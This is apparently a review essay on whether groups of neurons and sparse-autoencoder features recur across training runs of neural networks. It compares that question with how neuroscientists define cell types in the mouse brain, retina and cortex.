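| Alphabet | One letter, and less strongly tokens that begin with it | 18 of the 26 letters |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as a comma | Mostly layers 4–6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Plurals, negation or verb forms | Throughout the network |
| Topic | A subject or region, such as medicine or places in Japan | Not fully catalogued |

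Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by their output weights. Prediction neurons promote a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons make such a set less likely. Suppression neurons fire more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. They suggest that several imperfect neurons of both kinds combine into a more reliable estimate of whether a token from the set, such as a year, will come next.

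A few neurons have large weights but hardly affect any token's score directly. When Gurnee and colleagues raised the activation of one such neuron in the last layer, the model's running state became larger. Because the model rescales this state before making a prediction, all the scores moved closer together and the model became less certain, while the ranking of the correct token barely changed. They call this an entropy neuron, after the usual measure of uncertainty. They found another neuron that writes in almost the opposite direction and makes the model more certain.

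The matching procedure compared neurons one at a time, and people grouped the matched neurons afterwards. Recurrence therefore shows that a neuron for the letter B is not an accident of one run, but it is weaker evidence that the alphabet neurons form a unit. The eight missing letters may have neurons just below the threshold, or no neurons of their own. The best evidence for whole families is their members' position in the network. Prediction neurons become more common after the midpoint, and suppression neurons outnumber them at the very end. This pattern appeared in all five GPT-2 medium runs and was largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

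### When universal neurons appear and what removing them does

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same score to five GPT-2 small models at three checkpoints. The share of neurons that were universal was 4.74% at 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% at 200,000 and 5.71% at 300,000. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% were in the last two layers. Most of the growth must have happened before the first checkpoint, so the study can't show when these neurons first arise.

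The share depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6, but it grew during training in every case.

Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, by far the most in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed very little, which is hard to accept as described because those make up about 94% of the neurons. They may have used a smaller control group, but they don't give its size. A fair control would also match the neurons' weights, because universal neurons tend to have large weights and could have large effects for that reason alone. Nandan and colleagues left the ablation of whole families to future work.

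Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models from different families, including Pythia, OPT and Qwen 2.5, with up to 30 billion parameters. They count two neurons as a match if each is the other's closest counterpart in the opposite model. The number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as

matches ∝ N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

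If α is 0.6, a tenfold increase in neurons gives about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. Gurnee and colleagues had wondered whether the share shrinks in larger models but had too few models to tell. In larger models, the matched neurons were also more selective and more specialised in subjects such as code and mathematics.

### Dictionaries trained twice on the same data

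Most neurons don't recur, and Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of the learned features in their Llama dictionaries were shared, though they used a strict definition of sharing. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

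By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, an average of about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features made sense to a reader. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted its activity well.

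Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and that it can be much higher than this suggests. Their measure also pairs the features one to one, but it averages the similarity of the decoder directions over all pairs:

consistency = (1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, a′ᵢ)|

Here aᵢ and a′ᵢ are the directions of the i-th pair and n is the number of pairs. On Pythia 160M, SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features per token reached about 0.80.

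The two results are closer than they look. If 60 of 100 pairs have a similarity of 0.98 and the other 40 have 0.53, the average is 0.80, but at most 60% count as shared under the stricter definition. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

Similarity varied widely around the average. The rarest features had a mean similarity of 0.51 to their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96. Partners with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of partners' automatic descriptions from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 1.7 for the pairs with the least similar directions and 8.3 for those with the most similar.

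Training runs can disagree with one another even when each recovers the true features well. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data with only 80 true features. The SAEs scored 0.95 against the true features but only 0.77 against one another. Song and colleagues attribute this to the surplus capacity, which lets each run represent the same true feature differently. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the first score covers only the 80 best-matched features and the second covers all 160.

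A dictionary can also perform well while many of its features would still change with more training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a supernode built from these features would reappear after retraining.

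### Groups that return when their members don't

If a group of related features occupies a region of a network's activation space, each SAE training run might divide the region differently and still cover all of it. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in arbitrary directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 nearly perfectly with every seed. A learned feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the features learned for this group covered similar subspaces from run to run.

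This resembles the unstable features in GPT-2, which also covered much the same region in every run. But those features spread over about 60% of the available dimensions. They form a far larger group than a family of related features, and an analyst can't use that group to decide which features belong in one supernode.

These unstable features also matter less individually. They fire less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often concern fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, and this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

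Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested effects instead of directions, using the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its best match from another seed's SAE, and compared the two changes in the network's output:

error = Σ |change from match − change from original|² / Σ |change from original|²

A match passed if its error was at most 0.25, which allows, for example, a change in the same direction but half as large. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the matches passed. When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, none passed.

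Li also tested whether several features together could replace one that had no close counterpart in the second SAE. One method summed up to eight features from that SAE, and another fitted a weighted sum of all of them. These combinations hardly helped. In the setting where 1,790 of 2,560 single matches passed, the fitted sums raised the number to 1,852. If training had merely split the missing features into several pieces, the combinations should have replaced them.

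This result is consistent with the finding about shared subspaces, because two sets of features can span the same plane and still fire on different inputs, so removing them has different effects. The networks and the kinds of SAE also differed. Still, this result means that an analyst can't assume a group of features from one dictionary will replace a missing feature from another.

Neither study sorted the features of each dictionary into families and then compared the families. For supernodes, one could train two transcoders with different seeds, build a "Texas" group in each by the same rule, and use Li's measure to compare the effects of removing each group. If the groups' effects agreed better across seeds than the effects of single features did, the group would be a more stable unit than its members.

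### Communities across ten million prompts

A group can also recur across texts within one model. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons that repeatedly matter together, without choosing a task first. They used about ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, and scored each neuron at the last token of each prompt:

score = |h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

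Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. The score estimates how much the neuron affects that token, so there is no need to ablate every neuron on every prompt.

On each prompt, the software kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. It linked two neurons if they appeared together far more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then used a standard algorithm to find densely linked groups, which Shilov and colleagues call communities. The algorithm has a setting for how fine the groups should be, and the researchers pooled the results of six settings because no single setting suited every behaviour.

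Each community then had to pass three tests on new prompts, within some set of the layers it spans:

1. Removing the community changes the prediction considerably.
2. Removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers also changes it considerably, so the layers matter for this prompt.
3. Keeping only the community in those layers, and removing the other neurons there, changes the prediction very little.

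The second and third tests spare a few neurons that matter on so many prompts that the software treats them as always on.

Thousands of communities passed testing on at least some prompts. One has six neurons in six layers and makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". On random prompts that end in "an", removing these six usually changed the prediction drastically. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, usually preserved it. Other communities close brackets, complete phrases such as "each other", or copy a name from earlier in the text.

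For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. A pass on a single prompt could be luck, because the search covers many communities and sets of layers. To check this, Shilov and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers. At least one shuffled community passed for 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real communities. The real communities did better than chance, but the method found no passing community for about nine in ten prompts.

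The ranking that recovered 17 of the 28 addition neurons tested the researchers' method for scoring neurons. On questions about hours, months and weekdays, it recovered between 77% and 93% of the known neurons. These results support the scoring more than the grouping, because the researchers supplied the arithmetic prompts and ranked the neurons individually. However, the search without a chosen task produced an eight-neuron community for addition in layers 18 and 19.

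Shilov and colleagues also removed every possible subset of the "an" community. Removing any one neuron made almost no difference, because the others compensated. Keeping only the neuron in layer 14 preserved much of the behaviour, but two others could largely replace it. In the community for copying names, by contrast, removing a single neuron was enough to disrupt the prediction.

These results all come from one trained model. They show that the communities recur across texts, but not whether a second Llama trained from a different seed would have them.

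### Shared text and shared architecture

Architecture and input text can't produce most of the recurrence without training. Dravid and colleagues found few matches between untrained networks, and the number of matches didn't grow steadily with network size. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of features stable across seeds collapsed, even though automatic descriptions of those features could still score well. In this case, stability across seeds therefore distinguished trained from random networks better than description scores did. These results only partly answer the objection that networks with the same architecture and training text might resemble one another whether or not the shared neurons do anything useful.

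The training text is harder to rule out as the cause of the recurrence. The models that Dravid and colleagues compared differ in architecture and training data, but they all learned from large collections of human writing. In English text, "an" nearly always precedes a vowel sound, so learning the rule helps every model predict its training text. A group that recurs for this reason is still in the network and is not an artifact of the analysis.

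The objection is stronger when the data leave a pattern in the network that the network doesn't use. For example, the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the representations of numbers may only reflect the data, because they also appear in the raw frequencies of numbers in text. Recurrence alone doesn't show whether the network uses a pattern, so it has to be combined with ablation. The "an" neurons have passed ablation tests but no test across seeds, while the alphabet neurons have passed tests across seeds but no ablation test.

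### The neurons that don't return

Between 95% and 99% of the neurons in these GPT-2 and Pythia models failed the test for universality, yet models trained from different seeds perform about equally well. Dravid and colleagues attribute this to superposition. In their account, features differ greatly in how much they improve a network's predictions. The most valuable features each have a nearly dedicated neuron, so they look the same in every run, while the rest share neurons in combinations that vary between runs. Larger networks can isolate more features, but they also represent many more in mixed form, so the isolated share falls. If so, recurring neurons should become more selective than the others as models grow, and Dravid and colleagues found that they do.

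If this is right, many non-recurring neurons carry recurring features, and a dictionary should recover some of those features. The seed experiments with SAEs suggest that dictionaries recover common features well and rare ones poorly.

Researchers' counting method may also miss some families. Suppose two runs each learn ten curve detectors that together cover the full circle. Each detector fires evenly over its own 36°, but the borders in the second run are shifted by 18°. Every detector shares half of its range with its closest counterpart, so if all angles are equally common, the correlation between them is 0.44. None of the 20 neurons could reach an excess correlation of 0.5, although both families cover the same angles in 36° steps. Scoring the family as a whole would require testing whether one run's detectors can jointly predict the angle that the other run's detectors encode.

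## Cell types in neuroscience as a comparison

Neuroscientists have sorted brain cells into types for more than a century, and they also argue about whether the types exist in the brain or are produced by the analysis. They have two advantages over people who group the units of an artificial network. They can measure a cell in several independent ways, and biology gives them a reason to expect types.

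### Definitions that follow the instruments

Researchers can classify a neuron by the genes it expresses (copies into RNA), its shape, its electrical response to injected current, the cells it connects to, or its function, such as responding to movement in one direction. *Representing and extracting knowledge from single-cell data* notes that definitions of cell types have largely depended on the available technology, from microscopes to machines that sort cells by their surface proteins.

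The main measure used to classify neurons still differs between species, as Zeng (2022) explains in *What is a cell type and how to define it?*. Researchers classify fruit fly neurons mainly by shape and connections, because they have mapped both across the whole fly brain. In mammals, they classify neurons mostly by gene expression, because sequencing can measure thousands of genes in each of millions of cells.

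Zeng writes that the field still has no consistent definition of a cell type, and that the measures used to classify cells often give conflicting results. The Petilla Convention of 2005 tried to standardise the names of one group of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. According to *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification*, the convention fell short of expectations. Laboratories often gave the same name to neurons with different shapes, or different names to the same kind of neuron.

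Zeng and Sanes (2017) borrowed their principles for defining cell types from the classification of species. They propose defining types by several quantitative features, drawing borders where the variation is discontinuous, and arranging the types in a hierarchy. On this view, a cluster of cells with similar gene expression is only a candidate type. The case for calling it a type is stronger if its cells also have similar shapes and firing patterns, which is the separate-measure test applied to cells.

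*Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates* summarises another definition, proposed by Arendt and colleagues, which counts cells as one type if they are more closely related by evolution to one another than to the organism's other cells. In their account, a new type needs its own set of transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. Zeng considers gene expression a good proxy for cell type because it reveals these controls.

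### The mouse brain in four levels

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sequenced about 7 million cells from 317 mice and kept the 4 million of the best quality. They sorted these into four nested levels:

| Level | Groups | Groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 34 | 29 |
| Subclass | 338 | 315 |
| Supertype | 1,201 | 1,156 |
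| Cluster | 5,322 | 5,205 |

One subclass, for example, sits only in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the small region that keeps the body's daily rhythm.

The software divided the cells into smaller and smaller clusters, as long as every pair of clusters differed in enough genes. In the larger of the two main data sets, a gene counted only if at least half the cells in one cluster expressed it, its average level differed more than twofold, and the share of cells expressing it was more than 70% lower in the other cluster. For example, if 90% of the cells in one cluster expressed a gene, fewer than 27% in the other could express it. Each gene added at most 20 points to a score that had to exceed 150, so two clusters had to differ in at least eight genes.

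This rule favours genes that are on in one cluster and off in the other. A gene that every cell in both clusters expresses doesn't count, even if one cluster expresses it three times as strongly. Cells that differ only in how strongly they express the same genes therefore tend to stay together.

The first full run gave 5,283 clusters. Yao and colleagues removed some that looked like damaged or merged cells, which left 5,200. They then noticed that some clusters of support cells contained gradual changes across the brain, and that some clusters of neurons in the hindbrain were very mixed. For these cells they lowered the threshold from 150 to 80, a score that four or five genes can reach. The count rose to 5,291, and 31 clusters from a separate set of cell nuclei brought it to 5,322. A threshold of 80 for the whole brain would presumably have given many more. Yao and colleagues warn that "not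 every cluster may represent a true cell type".

Yao and colleagues also used judgment to define the upper levels. An algorithm grouped the clusters by 534 transcription factor genes and produced 48 classes at one setting and 240 subclasses at another. The researchers inspected the results, then merged and split groups until they had 34 classes and 338 subclasses. They had chosen the genes partly because the resulting groups fitted what was already known about where cells sit and how they develop.

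The upper levels are still better supported than the lowest one. When Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the cells and tested it on the rest, its median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. Both figures are inflated because the classifier used genes selected for telling the clusters apart, but the difference between them is still evidence that subclasses are more distinct than clusters.

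A cell's position in the brain is better evidence. Every subclass has its own spatial pattern, and groups with similar gene expression tend to be near each other. Yao and colleagues looked at positions when they adjusted the groups, so the match is partly built in, but they say the adjustments affected only a small fraction of the clusters. The clusters also combine cells from different animals, and half of them contain cells from at least 14 mice. This is weaker evidence than agreement between training runs with different seeds would be, because the researchers clustered cells from all the mice together instead of repeating the analysis on separate sets of animals.

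### Cells that keep their distance

The best evidence for discrete cell types comes from the retina, whose ganglion cells carry visual information to the brain. Ganglion cells of the same type are spaced apart from one another, while the positions of different types are independent. The usual explanation for the spacing is that each type has to cover the whole visual field.

*Four alpha ganglion cell types in mouse retina* uses this spacing to test whether groups of cells are "natural cell types" or need further division. If an analyst has merged two equally common types, the area close to any cell will contain no others of its own type but the usual number of the other, so the group's density there will fall to half its average instead of almost to zero. If the analyst has split one type in two, cells in one half will avoid cells in the other, which cells of different types don't do. In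 the study, the three groups with unique molecular markers each showed clear spacing. *Spatial distribution and functional integration of displaced retinal ganglion cells* applied the same test to 281 candidates for another type and found an empty zone around each cell with an effective radius of about 66 micrometres.

Spacing is valuable evidence because clustering by gene expression does not use a cell's exact position. There is no reason to expect an arbitrary cut through a continuous range of cells to produce two evenly spaced sets.

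Different measures also give similar numbers of types. *Unified classification of mouse retinal ganglion cells* (2022) sorted 1,859 cells into 42 types by their responses to light. Shekhar, Whitney and colleagues (2022), in *Diversification of multipotential postmitotic mouse retinal ganglion cell precursors into discrete types*, worked with 45 types based on gene expression. A third classification, based on anatomy, has 47. Similar totals don't prove that the schemes group the same cells together. For example, one of the 45 gene-based types corresponds to two known functional types.

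The anatomical classification also shows that a test stops being independent once researchers use it to form the groups. *digital museum of retinal ganglion cells* tests the idea that the combined branches of one type should cover the retina at a roughly uniform density. But Eyewire, the project behind it, explains that the researchers used this density to guide the division into 47 clusters, so uniform coverage is not separate evidence for those clusters.

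Some accepted types fail the spacing test. *The mosaic of AII amacrine cell bodies in rat retina* (Liu, Peter and colleagues, 2022) examines a common cell that passes signals between other retinal neurons. A standard index of regularity divides the average distance to the nearest neighbour by the standard deviation of that distance. Random points score about 1.9, and earlier studies found about 4 for AII cells, which looked clearly regular. But the random-point baseline ignores the space that cell bodies of any type take up, which alone keeps their centres apart. When Liu and colleagues simulated cells of the right size and density, placed at random without overlapping, they couldn't tell the result from the real arrangement.

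The test may not work outside the retina either. *Functional cell types in the mouse superior colliculus* looked for the same pattern in a region that receives signals directly from the retina. Neurons of the same functional type didn't avoid each other there, and a neuron's nearest neighbour was often of its own type.

### Continuous variation in the cortex

In the cortex, researchers can test gene-based types with Patch-seq. They record a neuron's electrical responses through a fine glass pipette, fill the same neuron with a stain that reveals its shape, and then draw out some of its contents to sequence the RNA.

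Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, recorded the gene expression and firing of more than 1,300 neurons, and the shape of many of them. They matched the neurons to 77 types that a parallel study had defined by gene expression. These types belong to broader families, many of them named after a gene that their members express. The families had largely distinct shapes and firing patterns. *Pvalb* neurons, for example, fire very fast.

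Within a family, the types had no such clear borders. Scala and colleagues compared 200 pairs of types from the same family and found that types with more similar gene expression also behaved more similarly, with a correlation of 0.60. A tree with many small, separate branches could also produce this correlation, so variation inside single types is better evidence for a continuum. In one type from the *Vip* family, neurons differed in how far their voltage rebounded after an inhibiting current ended. Those with a low rebound also had gene expression closest to that of a neighbouring low-rebound type. Some types, such as the chandelier cells, were more uniform.

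Gouwens, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Morphoelectric and Transcriptomic Classification of Cortical GABAergic Cells*, studied inhibitory neurons in the visual cortex, where earlier work had found 60 types by gene expression but only 26 by shape and electrical behaviour. They recorded 4,270 neurons, reconstructed the shapes of 517, and used all three measures together to define 28 types. Adding shape and electrical behaviour to gene expression therefore removed more than half of the borders between the gene-based types.

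Gouwens and colleagues also found that most pairs of gene-based types differed significantly in their electrical behaviour, but this doesn't show that the types are discrete. If someone divides a crowd into people above and below 170 cm, the two groups will also differ in average shoe size, although neither height nor shoe size has a gap at that point. Agreement with a second measure can confirm that the cells are in a meaningful order, but not where the boundaries between types belong.

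### Gaps and gradients

Scala and colleagues suggest that cortical neurons resemble a banana tree, with its few large leaves, more than an olive tree, with its many small ones. They argue that cluster analysis assumes discrete types, so an exhaustive list of types might be unattainable.

Yao and colleagues defend the hierarchy as a general framework and compare it to the classification of species, since cell types are also products of evolution. But they accept that a tree can't capture all the relationships between cell types, because gene expression also reflects a cell's connections, function and current state. An apparent continuum between types can also be an artefact, as can an apparent border. In Yao and colleagues' data, damaged cells and mixtures of several cells could look like intermediate types, and Scala and colleagues can't fully exclude technical causes for some of the variation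 they saw.

The lack of a gap on one measure is also weak evidence of a continuum. Two equally common groups with the same bell-shaped spread have a gap between them only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. If the groups differ by 1.5 standard deviations on each of four independent measures, no single measure shows a gap, but the best combination of the four puts them 3 standard deviations apart, which is enough to show one. Scala and colleagues separated the families best when they combined shape with electrical behaviour, but even then the types within a family rarely formed isolated clusters, so a real continuum is the more likely explanation there.

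The answer probably also depends on the brain region. Yao and colleagues found fewer but very distinct neuron types towards the top of the brain, including the cortex, and many closely related types towards the bottom.

### What carries over to networks

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes the search for images that excite a unit as "the single-unit electrophysiology of artificial neural networks". It also notes that some units in image networks resemble neurons in the visual cortex, such as detectors for edges at particular angles. But these units and neurons are alike in what they respond to individually, and two systems can share edge detectors without their units dividing into types in the same way.

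The methods for classifying cells carry over better. The 28 neurons that Llama uses for addition have the same period in their activations and in their output directions, the kind of agreement neuroscientists look for between genes and firing. The atlas is a reason to trust broad groups more than fine ones. Lowering its threshold from 150 to 80 has much the same effect as training a larger dictionary. In the cortex, a family can be real while the divisions inside it are arbitrary, as with features that cover neighbouring stretches of a curve.

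A network offers fewer independent measures, however. Two neurons in the same MLP layer have the same activation function and the same number of connections, so they differ only in their weights. Nothing in a network corresponds to gene expression, which researchers can measure in a cell they have removed from its circuit. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that standard artificial units leave out the brain's variety of cell types and chemical processes, but it describes the ability to edit a network directly as an important advantage. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that interpretability researchers don't have to deal with the noise found in brain recordings.

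Ganglion cells of the same type are spaced evenly across the retina, which suggests a test for neuron families. If InceptionV1's ten curve detectors cover the circle in the same way, their preferred angles should be about 36° apart. The smallest gap between ten random angles would average only 3.6°. Evenly spaced angles would support grouping the detectors as a family, as long as nobody had used the angles to choose its members. The test would be less convincing for features from a learned dictionary, because the sparsity penalty used in training could space them out by itself.

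It is also unclear which part of a network corresponds to a cell type. The retina needs many cells of each type because each cell covers a small area. InceptionV1 applies every detector at every position in the image, so one neuron does the job of an evenly spaced population of cells. A cell type may therefore correspond to a single curve detector, and the family of ten curve detectors to a subclass.

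### Why cells come in types

Every cell in an animal has essentially the same genome, and transcription factors determine which parts of it a cell uses. A small set of transcription factors can switch on many genes together, so cells that share that set resemble one another in many ways.

Ganglion cells separate into distinct types gradually. Shekhar and colleagues sequenced young ganglion cells from mice at several ages and clustered them with the same method each time. They found 10 clusters on day 13 of embryonic development, 12 a day later and 38 five days after birth, compared with 45 in adults. Sample size can't explain the increase from 12 to 38, since the 12 clusters came from 17,100 cells and the 38 from 17,386. The borders between clusters also became sharper with age.

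Development doesn't guarantee discrete types at every level. *Development, Diversity, and Death of MGE-Derived Cortical Interneurons* notes that many broad classes of inhibitory neuron in the cortex match the part of the embryo they come from. Researchers have not yet tested whether each finer subtype has its own function. Scala and colleagues also found continuous variation in animals that had a full developmental programme.

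Artificial networks have no counterpart to this programme. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that they lack true inheritance and developmental constraints, so tools that compare species or follow development would need substantial changes to work on artificial networks. A neuron in an MLP starts with random weights, and training adjusts them without copying a shared identity from one neuron to another, so a family of neurons needs an explanation other than common descent.

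The training data and the objective could play part of this role. Curves appear in photographs at every angle, so a network that benefits from one curve detector will probably benefit from others. Dravid and colleagues give the data and the objective a similar role in language models, proposing that the most useful features get nearly dedicated neurons. Their comparison of models of different sizes fits this proposal, but such models also differ in many other ways. Nandan and colleagues' checkpoints began too late to show how universal neurons arise.

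Researchers could borrow Shekhar and colleagues' design and cluster a network's neurons with one fixed method throughout training. If training acts like development, the clusters should become more numerous and more distinct. To test whether the data create the families, they could train one set of image networks on upright photographs and another on the same photographs rotated at random. Upright photographs contain some angles more often than others, so if the data are the cause, the networks trained on rotated photographs should have more evenly spaced curve detectors, with fewer missing angles.
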